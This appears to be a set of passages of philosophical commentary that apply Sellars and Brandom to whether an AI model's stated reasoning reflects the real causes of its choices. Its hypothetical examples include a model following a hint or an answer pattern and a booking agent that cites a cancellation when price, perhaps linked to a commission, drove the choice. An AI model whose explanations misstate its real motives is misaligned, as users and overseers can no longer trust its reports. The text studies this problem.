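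Sellars would ask what lay behind the model's written reasoning. If the hint was that a professor favours answer C, Jones could posit an unspoken thought that the professor favours C, which gives the model some reason to choose it. But if the model chose C only because the last few right answers had been C, that pattern might cause the answer without giving a reason for it. The experiments also provide the independent evidence that developers would need to train a model's self-reports as Jones trained Dick's.

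Brandom could say that the agent's "because" commits it to claiming both that the cancellation led it to book and that the cancellation justifies the booking. If the agent chose the 19:05 for its price, it should withdraw the first claim, even though the booking was justified. The user then also has reason to be more careful about accepting the agent's other explanations, especially if the firm earns a commission on the tickets it sells.

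An investigator who has only transcripts of an agent's actions and writing can still try to infer its motive. The inference is strongest when the actions would make little sense without that motive, and weakest when it relies on the agent's own explanations.
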